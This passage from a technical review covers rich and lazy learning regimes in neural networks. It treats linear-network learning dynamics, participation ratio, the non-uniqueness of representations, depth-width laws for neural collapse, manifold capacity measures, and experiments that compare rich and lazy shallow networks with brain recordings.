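where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. These equations make a² and b² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. If a and b both start near zero, the difference is near zero and they end up equal. Training stops when ab = s, which means that a² = s. Since the input has variance 1 along v, the representation has variance a² along the corresponding hidden direction. The eigenvalues of the hidden covariance are therefore the singular values of the target map. *From Lazy to Rich* extends this result to initial weights that are not aligned with the modes, provided that the two layers start balanced, with W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

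A wide lazy network starts from large random weights instead. The weights into and out of the hidden layer for one mode are now two long vectors, **a** and **b**. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the output **a**·**b** starts near zero even though both vectors are long. Let c be the squared length of each. Under the same equations, the squared length of **a** + **b** grows by some factor g while that of **a** − **b** shrinks by the same factor. It follows that

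**a**·**b** = c(g − 1/g)/2 and |**a**|² = c(g + 1/g)/2

Training ends when **a**·**b** = s. Eliminating g gives the final eigenvalue:

|**a**|² = √(c² + s²)

When c is small, the eigenvalue is close to s, as in the balanced solution. When c is large, it stays close to c in every input direction, whatever the target.

### Ten inputs and two targets

Suppose two targets, A and B, each map ten inputs to ten outputs. Target A has singular values 3 and 1, and its other eight are zero. Target B has ten singular values of 1. The formula gives the following participation ratios after training.

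| Initial scale c | Eigenvalues for target A | Participation ratio, target A | Participation ratio, target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (rich) | 3, 1 and eight of 0.001 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.16, 1.41 and eight of 1 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 100 (lazy) | 100.045, 100.005 and eight of 100 | 10.0 | 10 |

The lazy values assume that the initial weight vectors are exactly perpendicular. With random weights and 1,000 hidden units, chance overlaps lower the participation ratio from 10 to about 9.9.

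On target A, the participation ratio falls steadily as training becomes richer. On target B, it is 10 at every value of c, although the networks learned in very different ways, with the tangent kernel growing a thousandfold in the richest network and by 0.005% in the laziest. No other measure based on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues could distinguish these networks either. CKA between the initial and final representations would be 1 in every case, as in the two-weight network. The low-rank measure D_LR of Nam and colleagues, which compares the features with the span of the learned outputs, would be 0 even for the laziest network, although a value of 0 is meant to indicate fully rich learning.

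These measures cannot detect rich learning on target B because the target uses every input direction equally, as random weights do. Dimension can reveal rich learning only if the target depends on fewer directions than the inputs span, or depends on them unequally.

### Learning one mode at a time

The rich network reaches its final geometry in stages. With a = b, the product z = ab follows

τ dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

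and its solution from a starting value z₀ is

z(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/z₀)

This is an S-shaped curve with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. The time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. If every mode of target A starts at 0.001, the mode with s = 3 is half learned at t = 1.33τ and the mode with s = 1 at 3.45τ.

The participation ratio therefore falls and then rises. It starts at 10 because all ten modes are equally small. By t = 2τ the strong mode has reached 2.95 and the weak one only 0.05, so the ratio is 1.04. It then climbs to 1.6 as the network learns the weak mode. An experimenter who compared only the last two stages would see dimension increase during rich learning.

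Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations. The networks were trained on 32 orthogonal inputs, with 1,000 output features generated from a five-level binary tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the curves closely, even though their modes were not separated at the start. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity did too, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

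In a lazy network, the initial weights determine how fast the network learns. *From Lazy to Rich* shows that when one layer is much larger than the other, every mode approaches its target along the same exponential curve, whatever its singular value. The shape of the learning curve can therefore distinguish rich from lazy learning on target B, even though the final spectrum cannot.

### The source of the low-rank bias

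Low-rank bias is the tendency of rich training to use as few directions as the task allows. It comes from the equations above, where each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight as a factor. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first and faster as they get larger. The rate is proportional to s, so a direction with s = 0 does not grow. After training from small weights, the representation contains almost only the directions that the target uses. If the initial weights are large, the unused directions stay at their original size, because nothing in the loss removes them.

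Nam and colleagues note that the number of modes that grow depends on the rank of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs, which often equals the number of outputs. A classifier with thousands of inputs and ten classes would therefore compress its inputs severely, often to about ten modes.

If the training data do not fully determine the function, the bias can also affect which function the network learns. *Get rich quick* derives this effect for two-layer linear networks with a particular structure of initial weights. The singular values of the learned map evolve under an implicit penalty, which is close to their sum in the rich regime and to the sum of their squares in the lazy regime. Suppose two maps fit the data equally well, one with singular values 1 and 0 and the other with 0.6 and 0.6. The rich penalty favours the first map, which has rank one, because its singular values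 have the smaller sum (1 compared with 1.2), while the lazy penalty favours the second, which has rank two, because its sum of squares is smaller (0.72 compared with 1).

The sum appears because a mode of strength s needs weights a and b with ab = s, so a² + b² is at least 2s, with equality when a = b. The smallest weights that implement a map therefore have a total squared size of twice the sum of its singular values.

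### Layers of unequal scale

So far, the rich network has started with two small layers of equal size. *From Lazy to Rich* solves the training of networks that start with

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this difference, so b² − a² = λ for every mode throughout training. Combining it with ab = s gives the final hidden eigenvalue:

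a² = (√(λ² + 4s²) − λ)/2

For target A, in a network with ten hidden units, the results are as follows.

| λ | Larger layer at the start | Hidden eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | First layer | 10.83, 10.10 and eight of 10 | 10.0 | 102 |
| 0 | Neither | 3, 1 and eight of 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | Readout | 0.83, 0.10 and eight of 0 | 1.2 | 102 |

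Learning is close to lazy at both λ = −10 and λ = 10. At λ = 10, the large readout dominates the tangent kernel and barely changes, while the small first layer aligns with the task. As λ grows, the hidden eigenvalues approach s²/λ, which is more uneven than s. Ranking these three networks by participation ratio would therefore make a nearly lazy one look the richest.

*From Lazy to Rich* calls this case a "semi-structured lazy regime". Whether it counts as feature learning depends on the definition, because the kernel stays nearly constant while the hidden activations change a lot relative to their initial size. Either way, the representation is useful. In a transfer experiment, networks first learned a hierarchy of living things, then learned a new feature of one item while their other weights stayed fixed. Networks with positive λ extended the feature to other items according to the hierarchy,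 and their error on those items fell as λ increased. Networks with negative λ did not generalise in this way.

The effect of an imbalance also depends on the network's shape. In a linear network with several inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, starting with much larger weights in the first layer than in the second causes the delayed rich learning that *Get rich quick* describes. The network first fits the data as well as it can along its initial direction, so it would look lazy if measured early in training.

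A readout that is large relative to the first layer makes a square linear network lazy, but it can speed up feature learning in a ReLU network, where each hidden neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. *Get rich quick* shows that this happens when the overall scale is small, because small movements of the first-layer weights then quickly change which neurons respond to which inputs.

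### Rich learning from large weights

Layers can be balanced even when their weights are large. In a network with one weight per layer, initial weights of 0.001 and 0.001 are balanced, and so are 5 and 5. *From Lazy to Rich* proves that balanced layers end with the rich representation whatever their absolute scale. In networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the final change in the kernel depended only on λ and was largest at λ = 0.

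Suppose a balanced network starts with ab = 100 in all ten modes and trains on target A. Its initial outputs are far too large, so training shrinks the modes to 3, 1 and, more slowly, 0. The participation ratio falls from 10 to 1.6, as it does when training starts from small weights. However, the learning curves look exponential, which is usually a sign of lazy learning. The final participation ratio and the learning curves therefore suggest different regimes.

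This result depends on leaving the initial output in place. If the experimenter subtracts it, as Chizat and colleagues did in their experiments, the modes move only from 100 to 103, 101 and 100. The participation ratio stays at 10.0 and the network is lazy.

Balance also requires more than layers of equal overall size. In a wide network with large random weights, the two layers can have the same total squared weight but occupy different hidden directions. The matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is then far from zero, and the network learns lazily. The size of each layer's weights is therefore not enough to predict the regime.

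### One function, many representations

The results above concern weights that gradient descent finds from particular starting points. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) asked which representations are compatible with a given function, regardless of how the network learned it. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ produce the same output as W₁ and W₂, but the hidden covariance changes from W₁W₁ᵀ to QW₁W₁ᵀQᵀ. The hidden layer can also represent input directions that do not affect the output.

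For target A, this freedom allows any participation ratio above 1 and up to 10 with exactly the same input-output map. Rescaling the two useful hidden directions to equal variance gives a ratio of 2, and adding the eight unused input directions at that variance gives 10. Braun and colleagues showed the same freedom in a network that had learned a semantic hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output.

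They then looked for properties that would restrict the representation:

- **Error on new data** does not restrict it, because this error depends only on the product W₂W₁.
- **Robustness to input noise** does not restrict it either, for the same reason.
- **Robustness to noise in the weights** does, because the extra error grows with the squared size of the representation and the readout.

With whitened inputs, the solutions most robust to weight noise have the smallest total squared weights. These are the balanced solutions with hidden eigenvalues s. In the example with unequal layers, the total is 8 at λ = 0 and 102 at λ = ±10, so the weight-dependent part of the noise-induced error is about 13 times as large in the unbalanced networks.

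Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activations but make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In other tests, they kept the function exactly the same while rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons that had no effect on the output. These changes did not affect test error but made it rise faster when the group added noise to the weights.

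This freedom also undermines common ways of comparing networks. In simulations that moved linear networks at random among solutions to the same task, how well one representation predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Geometric similarity, or the lack of it, is therefore weak evidence about whether two networks compute similar functions.

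Rich and lazy networks can compute the same function with different representations, so the geometry of a representation can carry information about how the network was trained. But several kinds of training can lead to the same geometry. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the imbalance b² − a² exponentially, so a network that first fitted its data lazily can later drift to the balanced solution. To infer rich learning from a compressed representation, a researcher must also know something about the initial weights and the training procedure.

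### Depth, width and the compression of classes

With more layers, the same approach can predict how tightly classes cluster. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means. This ratio goes to zero in neural collapse, the late-training state in which each class shrinks to a point. For linear networks with L hidden layers of width N, the paper derives the most probable representations given the training data and a Gaussian prior on the weights. The theory therefore describes the outcome of Bayesian inference, not the path of gradient descent.

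The derivation assumes that the similarities between inputs stay the same if one swaps samples within a class or swaps whole classes. Under this assumption, every layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor. When the network is wide and the noise in the targets is small, the total compression is

(ratio in the last hidden layer) / (ratio in the inputs) = e^(−w)

where w solves

w·e^w = μ(L/N)·e^(CL/N)

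C is the number of classes. If the prior preserves the scale of the signal from layer to layer, μ is the number of samples per class divided by the eigenvalue of the input similarity matrix that corresponds to differences between classes. Depth L and width N enter only through their ratio, L/N.

With C = 5 and μ = 20, a network with 16 layers of width 256 reduces the ratio to about 46% of its input value. Doubling both depth and width doesn't change this figure, but doubling only the depth lowers it to 28%, and doubling only the width raises it to 63%. As the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, the classes stay as spread out as they were in the inputs. Depth divided by width, L/N, therefore controls richness in this family of networks.

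Gawade and colleagues solved the full equations numerically for widths from 64 to 512, and the curves nearly coincided when plotted against L/N. They also trained 16-layer networks of width 256 on four classes of Gaussian data, using a noisy form of gradient descent. After a slower decrease in the first few layers, these networks followed the predicted factor per layer. The law is limited because it assumes a symmetry that makes the class means equally spaced from the start, and most sampled data lack this symmetry. For a nonlinear network on a task without it, an approximate version of the theory predicted the decrease qualitatively but underestimated how strongly the deeper layers of the trained networks compressed the classes.

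The ratio in the last layer is not enough to recover L/N, because it also depends on how well the inputs separate the classes. Dividing it by the ratio in the inputs accounts for that initial separation, but μ still depends on the data. In the group's calculations, less noisy inputs produced stronger compression per layer in networks of the same depth and width.

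## Two-layer networks and the separability of classes

A nonlinear hidden layer lets a network separate classes that no linear map of the inputs could. The nonlinearity also makes the learned representation much harder to calculate, so researchers usually train the network and measure the result. One such measure, manifold capacity, describes how easily a linear readout can separate the classes. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues proposed that the increase in capacity during training measures richness. They tested this on two-layer networks whose richness they set in advance, and proved a related result for networks trained for a single step.

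### From class manifolds to critical dimension

Capacity theory began in 1965, when Cover calculated how many randomly labelled points a linear classifier can separate. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended the theory to class manifolds. A class manifold is the set of representations of all inputs that share a label. If a linear classifier gives every point in a manifold the same sign, it also gives that sign to every weighted average of those points, so the theory treats each manifold as a solid shape, the convex hull of its points.

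Suppose that a layer of N neurons represents P classes, which are separable when the readout can use all N neurons. An experimenter can measure their critical dimension as follows:

1. Label each class +1 or −1 at random, with the same label for every point in the class.
2. Project all the points onto a randomly chosen subspace of n dimensions.
3. Check whether any linear readout of the n coordinates gives every point the sign of its label.
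4. Repeat with new labels and new projections. The proportion of successes estimates p_n, the probability of separation.
5. Do this for every n from 1 to N, and add up the probabilities of failure.

In symbols,

N_crit = Σₙ (1 − p_n)

capacity = P / N_crit

As n increases, the probability p_n usually rises steeply from near 0 to near 1, and N_crit is close to the value of n at which p_n passes one half. Classes that remain separable in a few random dimensions have a low N_crit and a high capacity. The definition printed in the 2025 paper sums p_n instead of 1 − p_n, which would make capacity fall as separation became easier. *Two Speeds of Learning* gives the correct sum.

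If each class is a single point, Cover's formula gives every p_n exactly. For four points in general position, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/2, 7/8 and 1 in one, two, three and four dimensions. The critical dimension is 7/8 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.5, and the capacity is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. For P points the critical dimension is (P − 1)/2, so the capacity is about 2.02 for 100 points and approaches 2 as P grows.

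Real classes have lower capacities because they contain more than one point. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the upper and lower limits for large P. The capacity is 2 if every class has shrunk to a point. If each class consists of M unrelated points, the readout has to separate MP points, and the capacity falls to 2/M, which is 0.13 for 15 points per class and 0.04 for 50. Capacity therefore depends on how many inputs the experimenter samples, and a comparison between networks is fair only if they have the same number of points per class. Cohen and colleagues divide the measured capacity by 2/M when they compare manifolds of different sizes.

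### What the random projections add

An ordinary linear classifier uses the best direction available. The random projections make capacity depend on how many other directions would also work. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two elliptical Gaussian classes in a plane. The classes have means μ and −μ on the horizontal axis, a spread of σ₁ along that axis and a spread of σ₂ along the vertical axis. The best readout uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its accuracy does not depend on σ₂. After projection onto a line at angle θ to the horizontal, the best possible accuracy is

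Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Vertical spread σ₂ | Accuracy along the best direction | Accuracy at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% |

When Chou and colleagues increased σ₂ in a simulation, the accuracy of the best classifier stayed flat while the critical dimension rose.

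In the linear networks with large initial weights, directions that the target did not use kept their original variance. A trained readout can ignore this variance, but it still makes the classes harder to separate in a random projection. Capacity could therefore differ between rich and lazy networks that are equally accurate.

### The mean-field formula

Estimating p_n for every n is slow. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, introduced a faster method for measured data, known by the initials GLUE. It relies on mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the measured manifolds with infinitely many random copies in a space of infinitely many dimensions. The result is a formula without projections:

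N_crit ≈ E[ min |v − t|² ]

Here E is the average over random labellings and over vectors t whose N coordinates are independent standard normals. The minimum is over all readouts v that give every point the correct sign under the labelling. The critical dimension is the average squared distance from a random vector to the nearest readout that works. It is small when many readouts work, because a random vector is then close to one of them. The capacity from this formula differs from the one based on projections by order 1/N.

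The formula gives the right answer in a simple case where each of P classes is a single point on its own coordinate axis. A readout works if it has the correct sign in each of those P coordinates. A random vector has the wrong sign in about half of them, and the nearest working readout sets those coordinates to zero. Each correction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so N_crit is P/2 and the capacity is 2.

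For each labelling and each t, a standard quadratic programming algorithm finds the nearest working readout. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues took two classes at a time, with 30 points from each, and averaged over 200 random vectors. With two classes, the critical dimension is 2 divided by the capacity.

The solution also identifies the points that limit separation. The difference between t and the nearest working readout is a weighted sum of at most one point from each convex hull. These points, called anchor points, play the same role as the support vectors of a standard linear classifier. As the labelling and t vary, each class's anchor point moves around its manifold. The GLUE measures describe the distribution of these points, so they depend mostly on the parts of a class that limit separation, whereas the participation ratio counts all variance equally.

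### Radius, dimension and alignment

Write each anchor point as s⁰ + s¹, where s⁰ is the average anchor point of the class, called its centre, and s¹ is the deviation from that average, called the axis part. For a single class, two quantities define the dimension and the radius:

b = (s¹·t)² / |s¹|²

c = (s¹·t)² / (|s⁰|² + |s¹|²)

The manifold dimension is D = E[b], the average squared length of t's projection onto the axis part. If a class is a round ball in ten dimensions, the axis part points in the same direction as t within those dimensions, and D is 10. If the ball is stretched along one direction, the axis part lies mostly along that direction and D is smaller. With several classes, matrices replace the vectors and D is an average per class.

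The manifold radius is

R = √( E[c] / E[b − c] )

Since c/(b − c) = |s¹|²/|s⁰|², the radius is the typical length of the axis part relative to the centre. A class whose anchor points lie twice as far from its centre as the centre lies from the origin has a radius of 2. The simplified definition in the main text of the 2025 paper omits the square root and would give 4. The formal definition, in the appendix, includes it, and the following approximation requires that version:

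capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

Very different geometries can have almost the same capacity:

| Radius R | Dimension D | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.21 |

Each class in the top row is compact and varies in many directions, whereas each class in the bottom row is spread widely in only a few. Increasing the radius affects capacity less when the radius is already large. To keep the same capacity, a network that increases R from 0.5 to 1 must reduce D from 25 to 10, while one that increases R from 2 to 4 needs to reduce D only from 6 to 5.1. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) gives a simpler rule, that capacity stays constant if R√D does. The two rules agree only when R is small, because capacity is then close to 1/(R²D).

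The approximation holds largely because of how R and D are defined. Substituting their definitions turns the right-hand side into P/E[c]. The mean-field capacity is instead P/E[a], where a is the squared length of t along the full anchor points, so the approximation ignores the overlap between t and the centres. This overlap matters little for classes that vary widely in many directions, and Chou and colleagues report that the approximation works well in practice. It fails for classes that have nearly shrunk to points. With R = 0.2 and D = 10, for example, it gives a capacity of 2.6, above the maximum of 2. Radius and dimension can explain why a capacity changed, but they are not independent evidence of the change because they are computed from the same anchor points as the capacity.

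GLUE also measures how the classes lie relative to one another:

- **Centre alignment** is the average absolute cosine between the centres of two classes. When it is high, the centres point in similar or opposite directions, which makes it harder for a readout to give them arbitrary labels.
- **Axis alignment** is the average absolute cosine between the axis parts of two classes. When it is high, the classes vary in the same directions.

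The group's papers differ on how axis alignment affects capacity. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* reports that higher axis alignment raises capacity, while *Two Speeds of Learning* describes it as lowering capacity. The earlier claim fits the theory better. Suppose every class is a very long line. A readout has to be perpendicular to all P lines if they point in unrelated directions, but if they are parallel, a readout perpendicular to one is perpendicular to all of them.

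In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) extended the theory to readouts that predict a number instead of a class, and found the same effect. In their model of spherical manifolds, correlated axes reduce the effective radius and correlated centres increase it. A correlation of 0.75 between axes halves it, while the same correlation between centres doubles it.

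Chou and colleagues checked the measures on pairs of synthetic clouds with 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions. The estimates followed the true dimension from 2 to 10 and the true radius from 0.8 to 2. However, strongly correlated centres also increased the estimated radius, and strongly correlated axes reduced the estimated dimension. A change in one measure can therefore come from a property that another measure is meant to describe.

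### Gaussian clouds at eight levels of richness

To test capacity as a measure of richness, Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on artificial data. They generated 100 clouds of 15 points in 1,000 dimensions, each with a random centre and a spread about half the centre's distance from the origin. They labelled each cloud +1 or −1 at random and tested the networks on new points from the same clouds.

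The networks had 1,500 hidden ReLU neurons and a random readout that stayed fixed throughout training, so even the laziest network had to learn by adjusting its hidden layer, though only slightly. The group set richness with the inverse scale factor, which ranged over 1, 4, 16, 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128, with 128 the richest. It trained 40 networks at each level for 100,000 epochs and measured their representations of the test data.

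Richer training produced higher capacity, and capacity distinguished the eight levels of richness better than accuracy, relative weight change, or how well the tangent kernel or the representation aligned with the labels. Chou and colleagues report the same relation between richness and capacity in two image networks. In the later repetition, critical dimension ranked all five levels correctly, but the levels covered a narrower range, from 1 to 16.

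In this experiment, each cloud counts as one manifold. The network learns a single labelling of the 100 clouds, while capacity is averaged over random labellings. A higher capacity therefore means that the clouds have become easier to tell apart in general, not only that the positive clouds have moved away from the negative ones.

Chou and colleagues also used capacity to compare representations before training, in the experiment that varied the dimension of the input clouds. They call an initial representation "wealthy" if it already contains many task-relevant features and "poor" if it contains few. They expected higher-dimensional clouds to give poorer representations. Ranking the representations by capacity gave the expected order, but ranking them by label alignment did not.

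This result is weaker evidence than the comparison across scale factors. Capacity falls by definition when the dimension of the manifolds rises at a fixed radius, so the experimenters varied one of the quantities that determine capacity. The experiment shows that a random hidden layer preserves the ordering of the inputs, but it doesn't independently show that representations with higher capacity contain more useful features. A stronger test would vary the quality of the initial representation another way, such as by pretraining the hidden layer on a related task, and then check which representations needed the least further learning.

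### Giving up radius to reduce dimension

Capacity rose steadily with richness. As training went from lazy to moderately rich, the clouds shrank in both radius and dimension. In still richer networks, the dimension kept falling but the radius grew. Chou and colleagues describe these patterns as different learning strategies.

The approximation for capacity shows why a lower dimension can increase capacity even when the radius grows. At R = 1, doubling the radius multiplies capacity by 0.625, so capacity rises overall only if the dimension falls by more than 37.5%. At R = 2, doubling the radius again requires a reduction of only more than 15%. The larger the radius already is, the smaller the fraction of capacity lost by doubling it. This explains how capacity can keep rising, but not why gradient descent moves the network in that direction.

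The same trade-off appeared within a single training run. Very rich networks first reduced both radius and dimension, then let the radius grow while reducing the dimension further. Someone who measured only the radius would see it shrink and then grow, and might wrongly conclude that the network had begun to lose what it had learned.

The strategy also depended on the initial representation. When the input clouds had a low dimension, this representation was already good, and networks mainly reduced the radius. When it was poorer, lazier networks reduced both radius and dimension, while richer ones, for example at an inverse scale factor of 16, traded a larger radius for a lower dimension.

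Task difficulty also mattered. The appendix describes two more sets of networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and 20 clouds of dimension 8. The first set had 27 readout tasks and clouds of radius 1, and its networks followed what the appendix calls a "compression" strategy. The second had three readout tasks and clouds of radius 0.5, and its networks followed a "flattening" strategy. The inverse scale factors covered overlapping ranges, from 1 to 150 in the first set and from 80 to 170 in the second.

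A given combination of radius and dimension therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of richness. Networks with the same scale factor can have different geometries if their inputs or tasks differ. Within a single experiment, the radius can be the same at two levels of richness, once as it falls and again as it rises. Capacity avoids this ambiguity in the Gaussian-cloud experiments because it combines the two measures, but for the same reason it does not show which strategy the network used.

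### What the one-step theorem proves

Chou and colleagues also proved that a form of capacity increases with richness in a simplified model. Each input x is a random d-dimensional Gaussian vector, and its label is +1 with a probability that depends only on β·x, where β is a hidden unit vector. The network has N hidden neurons and a fixed random readout **a**. A single gradient descent step updates the hidden weights, using learning rate η and the squared error over P_train examples. A larger η changes these weights more, so η serves as the known level of richness. The theorem applies in the limit where P_train, d and N all grow at the same rate.

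The proof starts from an earlier result that the first gradient step is nearly a matrix of rank one. After the step, the hidden weights are approximately

W₁ ≈ W₀ + ηγ **a**uᵀ

where γ is a constant that depends on the activation function, and u is the average of each training input multiplied by its label. Since the labels depend on β·x, the vector u points partly along β. The step therefore makes the hidden neurons more sensitive to the direction that determines the label.

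The proof then replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian features that have the same covariance. In this equivalent model, the effect of training on capacity depends only on τ², the proportion of the variance of β·x that no linear function of the hidden layer can recover. As η increases, τ² falls and capacity rises. Test accuracy also rises with η, so accuracy is an increasing function of capacity.

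The formula for τ² also implies a limit on what one step can achieve. As η grows without bound, τ² falls only to a fraction

1 / (1 + ψm²)

of its value before training, where ψ is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension and m is the average product of the label and β·x. For a label that is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4β·x)), which Chou and colleagues used in their simulations, m is about 0.73. With as many examples as input dimensions, even an extremely large step removes only about 35% of the variance that the random features fail to capture. With ten times as many examples, it removes about 84%. The amount of data therefore limits how much a single step can improve the features, whatever the learning rate.

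The theorem gives only limited support for capacity as a measure of richness. It covers one gradient step, and Chou and colleagues note that the Gaussian approximation may fail for later steps. It also assumes a fixed readout, which excludes the usual trade-off between learning features and adjusting the readout. The results are exact only in the limit of large networks and datasets, although they checked the formulas in simulations with 2,000 input dimensions.

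The theorem also uses a different capacity from the manifold capacity in the experiments. In the theorem, each manifold is a single point, and the labels come from the task instead of being random. Capacity is therefore the number of examples of this particular task that a linear readout could fit per neuron. If the labels were random, the theorem could not show any effect of feature learning, because the capacity of single points in general position is 2 whatever the features are. Capacity can exceed 2 with task labels because more predictive features make the points easier to fit.

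Finally, the theorem gives no reason to prefer capacity to simpler measures. In this model, accuracy would rank the networks equally well because it increases with capacity. Relative weight change would too, because the distance the weights move in one step is proportional to η. The case for capacity over these measures comes from the Gaussian-cloud experiments, where networks with nearly identical accuracy had different capacities.

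### Richness or separability

Capacity measures separability at one moment, so Chou and colleagues measure richness by how much capacity increases from the start of training. Final capacity alone would not distinguish some of the recurrent networks they found, which started with different capacities and ended with about the same one.

Rich learning can occur without an increase in capacity. Capacity, like CKA, does not depend on overall scale, so it would not reveal the rich learning in the two-weight network. Capacity also has little room to rise if the classes start out nearly as separable as single points.

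Rich learning could also lower capacity. Suppose that a network trained on two labels moves all the positive clouds to one point and all the negative clouds to another. The features would have changed drastically, but a readout could no longer give two positive clouds different labels. Separation would fail for nearly every random labelling if the experimenter treats each cloud as a manifold, but capacity would be the highest possible if each label is treated as one. So the same network can look very rich or very poor depending on how the experimenter groups the inputs. The Gaussian-cloud networks evidently did not collapse in this way, since their capacity kept rising with richness.

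Capacity is therefore best understood as a measure of how separable a chosen set of groups is, which tends to increase with richness when the task rewards separating those groups. It is closer to a measure of the quality of features than of how much they changed. Göring, London and colleagues found in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that existing theories mainly assess the strength of feature learning rather than the quality of the features.

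The evidence that capacity tracks richness comes from the researchers who developed the measure. The 2025 experiments and the 2026 repetition share two authors, Chou and Chung, and used the same kind of network and data. Two papers by other researchers use capacity to measure separability, but neither tests whether it can rank networks whose richness is already known. *Digital twins for understanding mechanisms of learning disabilities* uses published code to compare the separability of manifolds in each layer of personalised neural networks. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* measures the capacity, radius and dimension of responses to natural images in a model of a neural circuit. Two other studies, *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* and *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations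 on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, did compare rich and lazy networks, but they used other geometric properties, such as curvature.

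## Shallow networks made lazy or rich by their initial weights

Several groups have trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks simple enough that the relevant input features are known, using large initial weights to make the networks lazy or small ones to make them rich. In most of these experiments, the rich networks' representations occupy fewer dimensions than those of the lazy networks. The geometry also depends on the task and the activation function, so it can be quite different in networks trained in the same regime.

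### Two decisions about the same image

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images of a blurred blob whose centre took one of five horizontal and one of five vertical positions. The network had to judge the horizontal position in context A and the vertical position in context B, and two extra inputs signalled the context. The hidden layer had ReLU neurons, and the scale of the initial weights ranged from 0.01 (rich) to 3.0 (lazy).

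In the lazy networks, the input weights barely changed. Random weights roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so the representations of the 25 images formed a grid in each context. In the rich networks, this grid shrank along the irrelevant feature. Images that differed only in vertical position had similar representations in context A, as did images that differed only in horizontal position in context B. The representations in each context therefore lay on a narrow strip, and the two strips were perpendicular.

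The rich representations needed six principal components to reach 95% of the variance, and the lazy ones needed nine. The rich networks kept their full accuracy when all but three of their six components were deleted, while the lazy networks needed eight of their nine. The rich networks also tolerated more noise in the images, but the lazy ones learned up to ten times faster.

Counting dimensions would not distinguish the grid from the perpendicular strips, because in idealised form both have three: horizontal position, vertical position and context. If each has variance 1 in the grid, removing the irrelevant position in each context halves the variance along both position axes, and the participation ratio falls only from 3 to 2.7. The lazy network's components beyond these three must come from nonlinear mixtures of the features.

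Flesch and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to identify the arrangement. RSA compares the distances between all pairs of representations with the distances a hypothetical geometry predicts. The grid best fitted the lazy networks, and the perpendicular strips the rich ones. A third geometry, in which both contexts place the relevant feature on parallel axes, fitted worse in both regimes.

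The strips arise because the context inputs switch hidden neurons on and off. Suppose a neuron's input is x + 2 in context A and x − 2 in context B, where x is the horizontal position and lies between −1 and 1. In context A the neuron outputs x + 2. In context B its input is always negative, so the ReLU sets its output to zero. If the neurons active in each context receive only the relevant position, the irrelevant one disappears from the representation. In the rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden neurons responded in only one context. Deleting them reduced accuracy to about 70%, while deleting the neurons that responded in both contexts had no effect. In the lazy networks, it made little difference which group the experimenters deleted.

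### The comparison with brain recordings

Flesch and colleagues also trained 32 people to accept or reject pictures of trees based on leaf density in one context and branch density in the other. The group then recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). In early visual cortex, the distances between activity patterns depended mainly on branch density in both contexts. In three frontal and parietal regions, the perpendicular strips fitted the activity patterns best. People whose activity in these regions fitted the strips more closely also followed the two category boundaries more accurately in their choices, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

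Recordings from single neurons in two monkeys were less consistent. Perpendicular strips fitted the data from one monkey best, but a single stimulus feature dominated neural activity in the other. In December 2022, Flesch and colleagues corrected the monkey figures because they had swapped the labels for colour and motion.

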